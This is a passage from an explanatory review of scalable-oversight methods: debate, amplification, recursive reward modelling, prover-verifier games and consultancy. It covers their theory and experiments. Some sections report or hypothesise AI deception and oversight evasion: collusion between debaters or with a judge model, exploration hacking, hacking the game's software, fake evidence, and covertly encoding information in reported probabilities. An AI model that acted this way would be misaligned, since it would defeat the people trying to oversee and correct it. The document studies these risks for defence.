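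Random processes cause a different problem. The halving game can check a long simulation if each step is determined by the one before. Alice states the situation at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. But suppose the simulation is of 1,024 coin tosses, and Alice reports that all of them came up heads. Bob can't win by narrowing the debate to one toss, because heads is a plausible result for any single toss. He might instead point to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubted that a statistic that exposes the error always exists, and they left open how to debate a random process.

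### What the schemes could do with perfect models

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. To apply it to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

If H has to answer alone, it can solve the problems in P. If a model offers one statement for H to check, they can solve the problems in NP, such as finding a round trip through every town. An opponent's reply adds another level. The answer to question q is then "yes" if

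∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that there is a statement x by Alice such that, for every reply y by Bob, H accepts. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof takes a few lines, because a standard theorem already shows that every problem in PSPACE has this alternating form.

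One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The first player needs a move such that, for every reply, there is another good move, and so on to the end. Another is counting the primes below 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. This is the ledger game with 1,000 rounds. The judge adds or subtracts in each round and tests whether one number is prime at the end. The debaters, by contrast, would need about 2^500 steps to count the primes by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite.

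Leike and colleagues make the same argument for recursive reward modelling. With a single agent, the user checks whether a proposal x is good. With a helper, A1, the main agent A2 proposes x, A1 replies with y, and the user judges x in light of y. Each additional agent adds another "there is" or "for every" to the statement being checked. Formal mathematical statements typically need only a few of these. The definition of a continuous function, for instance, has the form "for every … there is … for every". Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

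Proofs from 2020 extended the comparison to more versions of the schemes. They give lower bounds, meaning complexity classes that a scheme can reach if every model is optimal and the person's own work takes polynomial time. Two of the bounds are for HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting each other that amplification approximates. In weak HCH people exchange ordinary text, and in strong HCH their messages can also contain pointers to texts of any length.

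| Scheme | Class it can reach | Problems in that class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification with weak HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Recursive reward modelling | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A proposed solution takes up to exponential time to check |
| Amplification with strong HCH | All decidable problems | Some program always gives the right answer in the end |

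Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Weak HCH reaches EXP because a computer's entire run can be written out as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. Each cell's contents depend only on a few cells in the row above, so a person can answer "What does cell j contain at step i?" by asking a few similar questions about the step before. The grid may have exponentially many rows, but the questions stay short because a row number has far fewer digits than there are rows. Recursive reward modelling reaches EXP by the conversion in which the person scores the agent on how closely it matches the team's answer.

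Cross-examination lets a debater rely on a solution far too long to write out, because questioning separate copies of the debater would expose inconsistent answers about it. The pointers in strong HCH remove the limit on length altogether.

This table doesn't show that amplification is better than debate. Small changes to the rules move a scheme up by several classes, and all classes above P are believed to contain problems no real model could solve in a reasonable time.

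Complexity theory also helps explain why debate uses a second model. A theorem shows that a single untrusted model with unlimited computing power could convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns the problem into algebra and tests it at random points. Chen and colleagues explain that this works only for problems with a precise mathematical definition. Human judgement is more like a black box, which a protocol can query but not look inside. People can say whether the expenses on lines 3 and 4 of a ledger were reasonable, but the algebra would also need something like a verdict on points between them, such as line 3.7, where there is no expense to judge.

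A result relativises if it still holds after a black box is added. Chen and colleagues quote the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Debate meets this condition because the judge only has to answer a real question about a real line. Chen and colleagues found that one model can also be enough in two special cases, when the result has to survive a small share of wrong judgements or when the black box has a simple algebraic structure.

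### The objection that nobody can train such models

These theorems describe models that always play optimally, and nobody can build a model that solves every problem in PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. Their reason is that a quantum computer can probably simulate any physical machine efficiently, and few researchers expect even a quantum computer to solve those cases quickly. They expect such an AI's advantage to come mostly from having learned things about the world that people haven't. If a scheme's safety case depends on optimal play, it may not apply to any model that developers train.

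Irving and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They call the results "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They intend the theorem to show that the judge's feedback need not limit what debate can do, in which case progress would depend on the models and on how well people can train them. A proof about optimal models is also a useful minimum test, because there would be little reason to trust a scheme with imperfect models if it rewarded wrong answers even from optimal ones.

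Any laptop can add up the ledger's 1,024 lines, so the example doesn't need a model with impossible powers. Debate still reduces the judge's work from 1,023 additions to ten. For such tasks, the important questions are how much effort the scheme saves the judge and whether an honest debater with realistic computing power can win.

Later theoretical work has produced protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the aim to that of cryptography, which seeks guarantees that follow from clear assumptions and still match how systems behave in practice. These protocols answer the objection for some problems, but obfuscated arguments remain a difficulty for others. UK AISI says on its Alignment Project website that all current debate protocols are insufficient in at least some way.

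Even when a winning strategy exists and is easy to carry out, training might not find it. Lechner and colleagues show this with a small example. One debater, the Proposer, repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and supports its answer with one of two arguments. The good argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the bad one leads the judge to believe whatever the other debater, the Responder, says. Suppose the Responder always agrees with the Proposer. There is a one-in-four chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, in which case it wins every round and has no reason to change. Over 1,000 rounds, this produces an average of at least 250 wrong answers.

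By the usual standard, a Responder that agrees every time is playing optimally, even though this seems like an obvious failure. The standard is based on how many rounds the Responder would lose in the worst case, which is when the Proposer is right and argues well. The Responder then loses every round whatever it says. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that a better reply could have avoided. Under this measure, the Responder does best by contradicting the Proposer every time, and the average total number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5. In another of their examples, even this correction isn't enough, and the debaters learn the right answers only if they cooperate.

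## What makes a check adversarial or cooperative, and the case for each

Suppose that Bob checks Alice's total for the ledger and reports no errors. How much his report is worth depends on whether he would have gained by finding one, and on whether he tends to make the same mistakes as Alice. It also matters whether somebody told him which side to take and whether he was free to change his mind. People use the word "adversarial" for all of these features at once, but a developer can choose each one separately:

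- With opposed rewards, one party gains when another loses.
- With assigned positions, the organiser decides which answer each party defends.
- With freedom to concede, a party can accept the other's point without losing by it.
- With independence, the parties make different mistakes and don't coordinate.

A check is adversarial when the parties have opposed rewards, so that one can gain by showing that another is wrong. Adversarial and cooperative checks can both involve assigned positions, concessions and independence.

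Many experiments with language models involve no rewards in this sense, because researchers tell an already trained model to win or to cooperate and don't train it on the outcome. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debaters that had to keep their first answers with cooperating models that could switch. The two groups differed in their instructions and in whether they could concede, so the comparison can't show what opposed rewards would do in training.

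### Hard cases

In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, both sides may give the same answer, yet their rewards remain opposed. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned debate into a formal game that shows what happens then. Each debater states a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true, and the judge settles on a number after hearing the arguments. Alice's score is

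|judge's number − Bob's answer| − |judge's number − Alice's answer|

and Bob's score is the same with the sign reversed. If Alice says 0.8, Bob says 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.7, Alice scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and Bob scores −0.2. If both say 0.8, both score zero, and neither gains anything by attacking the shared answer. The pressure towards truth comes earlier, when either of them could have gained by naming a better number than the other.

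Most experiments assign the answers instead. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe, so assigning positions puts one debater at a disadvantage. This helps the judge if the other debater's belief is true and misleads the judge if it is false.

Consultancy has no opponent, but it isn't cooperative either, because organisers typically give the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time and nobody is rewarded for exposing it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. The paper keeps the single adviser and uses checks instead of an opponent. The user verifies details one at a time, accepts the claim after enough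 of them pass, and rejects it at the first failure.

Suppose an adviser says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but it breaks a quarter of the speaker and room requirements. Eleven random checks would all pass only about 4% of the time. But a user who makes a mistake on 2% of checks would reject a sound schedule about 20% of the time. If the schedule broke only one requirement in a hundred, the user would need roughly 300 random checks for similar confidence. An opponent could instead point to a broken requirement directly.

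A critic that earns points for finding real flaws need not gain exactly what the author loses, even though it looks like an opponent. If the critic earns five points for each flaw and the author loses two, the pair gains three points whenever the author plants an easy mistake for the critic to find. If the critic's gain equals the author's loss, the pair gains nothing by planting mistakes. A critic that also earns points for correctly reporting sound work has no particular incentive to make the author fail. The helpers in recursive reward modelling can be rewarded this way.

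Academic peer review relies mostly on the referee's independence. The referee didn't write the paper, can recommend accepting it, and gets no official reward for rejecting it. The author can concede a point and revise. But a referee from the same field may share the author's assumptions, and one who competes with the author may gain from a rejection.

Prover-verifier training combines opposed and shared interests. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while a more powerful prover tries to convince it of one particular answer, right or wrong. The game has good solutions if the verifier commits to a strategy first or if both choose at once, but bad ones if the prover commits first. Intuitively, a prover that faces a fixed and reliable check can win only with evidence that passes it.

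*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied this to maths problems, using one language model with two prompts. As the helpful prover, the model wrote correct solutions meant to convince a smaller verifier, and as the sneaky prover, it wrote wrong solutions meant to convince the same verifier. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's solutions became as convincing as the helpful prover's. In later rounds, it struggled to produce convincing wrong solutions. But training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, which is discouraging for a method of supervising much stronger systems.

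*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a separate model to solve problems and trains a translator to present either that model's answers or wrong ones convincingly. The "sneaky" translator, which presents wrong answers, is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. This method therefore requires questions with known answers, whereas debate is meant to work without them.

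| Arrangement | Opposed rewards | Assigned positions | Free to concede | Independent parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | Yes | No | No, switching loses | No, usually copies of one model |
| Debate in most experiments | Often only instructions to win | Yes | No | Varies |
| Consultancy | No opponent | Yes, usually | No | Only one adviser |
| Critic paid for real flaws | Partly | Only the role of critic | Yes, if "no flaws" also pays | Varies |
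| Peer review | Officially not | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Prover-verifier training | Between sneaky prover and verifier | Yes | No | No, the provers can share one model |

### Why debate makes the rewards opposed

Training models to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, and Irving and colleagues considered a gentler rule that would reward both debaters when both are honest. They rejected it for the following reasons:

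1. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply to claims the judge can't check, so nobody can reward honesty directly.
2. If both debaters gain when their statements fit together and sound honest, they can gain from lies that fit together.
3. If each debater gains by exposing the other's lies, it no longer pays to lie together.

Suppose a judge accepts a popular falsehood 90% of the time and an awkward truth 60% of the time. Debaters who share a reward for convincing this judge do best by agreeing on the falsehood. In a zero-sum game, two debaters who tell the same lie each win half the time. If one of them instead tells the truth and attacks the lie, she gains whenever her chance of winning is above one half. Whether it is depends on the central claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

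The first premise holds for the questions scalable oversight is meant for, but developers can reward honesty on other questions. They can use problems with known answers, or plant errors as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, and hope the habit carries over. Cooperative schemes face the same limit. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) treats collaborative debate as a game that rewards both debaters for the information their messages add about the correct answer. Calculating this reward exactly would require knowing the correct answer, so the working protocol instead has the models fill gaps in each other's evidence and checks that their quotations match the source word for word.

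Some evidence supports the second premise, that models benefit from agreeing. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini acted as judge and accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which two stronger models agreed. The researchers call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". Nobody had trained these models on the judge's verdicts, so the traps were probably ordinary mistakes, but training on those verdicts would have rewarded such mistakes.

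The third premise is convincing as game theory. In many repeated games, Alice could let Bob's lie pass today in return for the same favour tomorrow. In a zero-sum game, Alice loses exactly what Bob gains from the favour, so remembering past debates doesn't change the best way to play, as Irving and colleagues point out. They add that the game could stop being zero-sum if a sufficiently capable debater hacked the software so that both sides win forever. They note that its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but are uneasy about relying on that.

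Training also has to find the winning strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions, but models may never get near an equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI researcher honest. Among other things, the developer would have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model never tries certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, both debaters might avoid a good counterargument that they don't want people to know about.

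One of their suggested tests is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward holds up, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. They also warn that the model standing in for the human judge could misrepresent people's judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. The judge model isn't a player, so making the game zero-sum between the debaters gives it no reason to be honest. Engels leaves such incentive problems out of scope and assumes that both debaters faithfully argue against each other.

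### Collusion and shared blind spots

Debate often pits a model against a copy of itself, which keeps the two sides equally strong but makes it hard to keep them independent. The copies might deliberately protect each other, or they might both miss the same error.

There is little evidence on whether models deliberately protect one another, and it comes from economic games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of the 16 models cooperated with copies of themselves about as much as with other models, or more. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) told models that they were playing against themselves in a game about contributing to a common pool. This changed their contributions by at most four points, and whether they rose or fell depended on the model and its instructions. Players in such games can all benefit from cooperating, so the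 results are a poor guide to a zero-sum debate.

Irving and colleagues suggested a defence that deliberately makes the debaters less independent. Each debater could read the other's activations from earlier turns, which are the numbers the other's network computed while choosing what to say. This would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily trivial to refute.

Shared mistakes are much better documented. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)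 also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If this continues, AI checkers will share more errors as people come to depend on them more.

Adding more checkers helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of k models provides if their errors have an average correlation of φ (phi):

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

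Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding any number of models with the same correlation would raise that to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

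Choosing a checker from a different model family doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, this happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers tested 15 models, using two methods to read verdicts from their activations. With one method, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the other method, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families. The formula shows why the gain is small. If both models accept 30% of false claims, lowering the correlation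 from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 16.6% to 14.5%. Halving both models' error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues could detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. But if both models accept only the false statement, their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Irving and colleagues worried about this kind of consistent falsehood, which can arise without any intention to deceive.

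Models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* by Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, then checked answers in a fresh context without being told which model had written them. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

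Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, since the model made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Asking about one specific visual difference between the proposed answer and an alternative worked better. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers, but it also overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones.

None of these studies trained the checkers against an opponent. One advantage of opposed rewards is that a debater that wins by finding errors might learn to spot many that an ordinary checker would accept. Opposed rewards can't help with an error that neither copy of the model can recognise.

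### The case for cooperation

Jiang and colleagues object that debaters learn to be persuasive, which isn't always the same as being honest. Irving and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. A Go player who is behind may start a large and risky fight, because losing by fifty points is no worse than losing by one. A losing debater may lie for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggested graded scores, so that telling a lie that is likely to backfire would be worse for the debater than losing narrowly.

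When a debate's length is limited, a debater can also avoid losing by stalling, as in the game studied by Kovařík and Carey. Suppose the question is whether an even number of four particular coins show heads, and each debater may uncover three coins from a much larger set. The honest debater uncovers three of the four, but the opponent uncovers three irrelevant ones, so the judge still gives each answer a 50% chance. If each debater could uncover four coins, the honest one could settle the question alone. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* reports cruder tactics in actual transcripts, including fake evidence and an overconfident tone.

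Even a debater that never lies can use a debate to serve a hidden aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater can choose the set that serves its aim. They analyse a protocol in which a debater reports probabilities and loses if its opponent shows that one is too far off. By changing its reported probabilities slightly, the debater can convey information about an unrelated matter and still win.

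The amount conveyed is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the shading, so a debater that halves the shading needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Holland and colleagues partly address this by having the opponent look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. A cooperative adviser could also choose which truths to mention, so this problem limits what opposed rewards can achieve but is not a reason to prefer cooperation.

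Assigned positions prevent useful concessions. In the form of debate that Jiang and colleagues analyse, each expert must keep defending its first answer, so the judge always faces a disagreement, even after one expert has privately recognised that the other is right. This objection applies less to the 2018 proposal, in which a losing debater can resign, although switching answers still counts as a defeat. That penalty is useful for training but wasteful when people just want the best answer from two existing models.

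Jiang and colleagues' last argument is that a weak judge can't settle a dispute between experts. Suppose two experts start out disagreeing, and one of them is right. Let t be the chance that they come to agree on the truth, d the chance that they still disagree at the end, and q the chance that the judge picks the right side in a dispute. If the judge accepts whatever the experts agree on, the chance of a correct verdict is about

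t + d × q with cooperation, and q with debate.

Suppose the experts agree on the truth 60% of the time, agree on the wrong answer 30% of the time and remain divided 10% of the time. A judge who can only guess between opposing sides is then right 65% of the time with cooperation and 50% with debate. A judge who picks the right side of a disagreement 80% of the time is right 68% of the time with cooperation and 80% with debate. The two methods are equally accurate when the judge picks the right side about 67% of the time.

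This argument assumes that a sufficiently weak judge learns nothing from the debate. The judge of the ledger can't add up 1,024 lines but can look up one. Debate is designed to raise q by narrowing the dispute to that line. The argument is therefore most relevant when experts can't reduce their disagreement to anything the judge can check.

It also assumes that the experts are honest and have a reasonable sense of how reliable their beliefs are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both methods similarly. Irving and colleagues argue for opposed rewards on the premise that the models may not be honest. How much weight to give each argument depends largely on what a developer already knows about the models.

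### Trust passed from helper to helper

Amplification and recursive reward modelling have no built-in opponent, but they don't assume that helpers are honest. Each helper the person can trust lets them judge harder work and so train the next helper. In recursive reward modelling, the person rates each helper instead of relying on an opponent to check it. In amplification, the person compares subanswers from copies of the model that each see only their own question and gain nothing by defending a particular final result. Debate doesn't need this chain of trusted helpers, because each debater faces an equally strong opponent whether or not earlier models were trustworthy.

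A chain of helpers can fail because ordinary errors build up. Suppose that training each generation adds two percentage points of wrong judgements, on top of some multiple of the previous generation's error rate. If the multiple is 0.5, the error rate never rises above 4%. If it is 1, the error rate reaches 20% after ten generations, and if it is 1.2, about 52%. Nobody has measured this multiple for a real series of helpers.

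A checker accepts more wrong answers when it shares blind spots with the model it checks. Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers over five rounds, without retraining, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model accepted them. At most 6% had become correct. A person might have caught some of these errors, but probably not by relying on a copy of the same model to find them.

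People judging without help can learn whether to trust a helper only on work they can check themselves. A helper with a hidden aim could behave well on that work and mislead them later, when they can no longer tell. It could do this without lying, by reporting only the flaws that suit it. Occasional tests with planted errors would give the person some direct evidence at each stage, as long as the helper couldn't distinguish them from real work. Another option is to add an opponent to a single step, such as a second helper rewarded for finding what the first one left out.

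### Agreement, advocates and investigators

Cooperation also takes communication, even between perfectly honest parties. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how much two fully rational agents need if they start with different beliefs. They exchange messages about some quantity, such as how good a plan is, until their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If the task has D possible states, they need at most on the order of

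D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

messages. With just 30 yes-or-no facts, D is already about a billion. An earlier result for agents who start from the same prior beliefs doesn't depend on D at all, so most of the cost comes from having different starting points.

This is an upper bound, and many tasks may need far fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, showing that no protocol can avoid the cost as the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. Two agents can also agree on a wrong estimate. Nayebi treats debate as a special case in which both debaters must agree exactly, but this fits debate poorly because a judge can pick a winner while the debaters still disagree.

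Economists were comparing opposed and neutral sources of information long before AI debate. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision maker who depends on interested parties that can withhold facts but can't forge them. They showed that competition between the parties can lead even a naive decision maker to the right decision. This requires that whenever the decision maker is about to make a mistake, some party prefers the right decision and can prove the relevant facts. Debaters couldn't forge facts in the debate about handwritten digits either, but they can in a debate conducted in words.

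In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked when it is better to hire two advocates than one neutral investigator. Suppose evidence for a new policy leads to its adoption, evidence against it leads to a ban, and finding both or neither leaves things as they are. If pay can depend only on the decision, an investigator who works hard and finds both kinds of evidence earns the same as one who does nothing. Two advocates avoid this problem, because each is paid when the evidence for their own side prevails. But each also has a reason to hide evidence for the other side.

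The case for advocates is weaker if the employer can pay for evidence directly. An investigator paid for each verified document, whichever side it supports, has a reason to look for evidence on both sides. Rewarding a critic for each confirmed flaw works similarly, as long as someone can confirm the flaws.

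## Experiments that compare adversarial and cooperative checking

The most informative experiment would train models by debate, by amplification and by recursive reward modelling on the same tasks, then compare the results. None of the best-known comparisons does this. In most of them, researchers tell already trained models to argue or cooperate, then count how often a judge reaches the right answer. Debate has usually been compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Newer experiments let two advisers work together, or train models on the outcomes of debates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, and left both training and iterated amplification to future work.

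### Judges who haven't read the story

The first trials with human debaters lasted only one or two turns and didn't significantly help the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates. They used hard questions about science-fiction short stories of roughly 6,000 tokens, which only the debaters had read. Nineteen people took part, 12 from New York University's debate team.

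Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and the organisers assigned one to each debater. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round, then stopped or asked for more. The judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

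After two extra rounds, a judge who was 90% sure of the right answer would score about −0.25, and one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer would score about −3.4. This scoring rewards judges for reporting how sure they really are.

In consultancy, one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, with twice as much space per turn as each debater had. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 46% of debate mistakes, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped. Michael and colleagues took this as a good sign for debate, because better debaters would overlook less while better consultants would hide more. But they acknowledge that dishonest debaters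 would improve too.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Human judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. An opponent is less useful when the adviser is bad at misleading people, as GPT-4 was. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended a right one. It also kept repeating quotations it had already used.

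Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the models more persuasive by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 possible arguments for each turn and a model pick the most convincing one. With these advisers, debate again did better.

| Study | Advisers | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
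| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The judge's accuracy fell when consultants were more persuasive. The debate result is one of the more encouraging for the method, since training would push models to become more persuasive.

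The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy is partly due to a weakness in the judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. For example, a judge that accepts 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones agrees with the consultant 90% of the time but is correct only 54% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues raise a different doubt about these results. In the data from Khan and colleagues, the verified quotations seemed to account for most of the benefit, and judges did better with the quotations alone than with the arguments added. Extra rounds didn't help either. So the judges may have gained more from seeing the right passages than from watching each side attack the other's case. People overseeing a much stronger AI may not have a source text and a program to check quotations against it.

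### Judges who lack the ability

A judge who hasn't read a story could answer the question by reading it, but a judge who can't follow graduate-level chemistry has a harder problem, which is closer to the one scalable oversight is meant to solve. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations. In three of their nine sets of questions, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which ranged from school maths to graduate science, the debaters and judge had the same information. The ninth set used images that everyone could see.

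In the main comparison, the debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its advantage over a judge with no help at all depended on the kind of question:

| Judge | Debate compared with judging alone, article hidden | Debate compared with judging alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
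| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the questions with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article. On the other questions, debate helped little. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the fairest tests because they were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to judge, and debate helped them little or not at all.

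The transcripts suggest why. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own, even though the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. They also examined 12 mistakes on questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In half of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in the way that suited its answer.

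This is evidence against untrained debate with weak model judges, but it's less clear what it implies for debate after training. Companies had trained these judges mostly to answer questions directly, so judging debates may have been unfamiliar. They had also trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them less convincing when defending a wrong answer. However, adding more rounds or picking the most persuasive of four arguments made little difference to accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call these results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method.

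### Why consultancy is a disputed baseline

A consultant that must defend the wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad adviser, so debate's advantage over it may show only that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing just the wrong one. Researchers chose this design as a worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. On many questions, though, real models give the right answer more than half the time.

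Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have given anyway. They call this open consultancy, or open debate if an opponent defends the other answer. Under open consultancy, judges mostly accepted the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. Under open debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same for both methods when nothing was hidden from the judge, but higher for open consultancy when an article was hidden.

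Two judges can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they oversee an adviser. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of answers at random is correct 74% of the time. A judge who accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is also correct 74% of the time. The first judge catches a tenth of the adviser's mistakes and the second catches half, so only the second gives the adviser much reason to improve.

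Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, extend this argument to a judge who believes whatever the adviser chooses to say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems, so this judge would score over 90% while providing no oversight.

They propose measuring how much an adviser gains by being honest. Suppose that an adviser argues for the right answer and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of 0.8. In a separate conversation, the same adviser argues for the wrong answer, and the judge gives that one 0.6. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. Using natural logarithms, the agent score difference is

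log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29

A positive difference means an adviser does better by being honest. The judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 both times, so the difference is zero. The measure also allows fairer comparisons between schemes, because it doesn't require a guess about how often an adviser would choose to lie.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as advisers. They replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, which equals twice the gap between the two probabilities. The best version of debate scored 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone, 1.23 for a single argument with no follow-up questions, and between 0.28 and 0.37 for consultancy.

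Debate's lead over consultancy looks very large, but its lead over the judge alone is small. Converted back into probabilities, the judge's average scores for the right answer were about 86% after the best form of debate and 81% with no help. The low score for consultancy might mean that conversation gives an adviser more chances to mislead, but the researchers also told only the consultants that their arguments didn't have to be correct. The measure is also limited because a model told to lie may not lie as well as one that has learned to.

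Consultancy might work better if the judge checked the adviser's claim detail by detail. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a person do this, and simulated it with language models as both adviser and judge. The judge rejected most of the wrong answers that the adviser had been told to defend. But when the adviser wasn't trying to mislead, the answers that the judge accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

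### Experts who may change their minds

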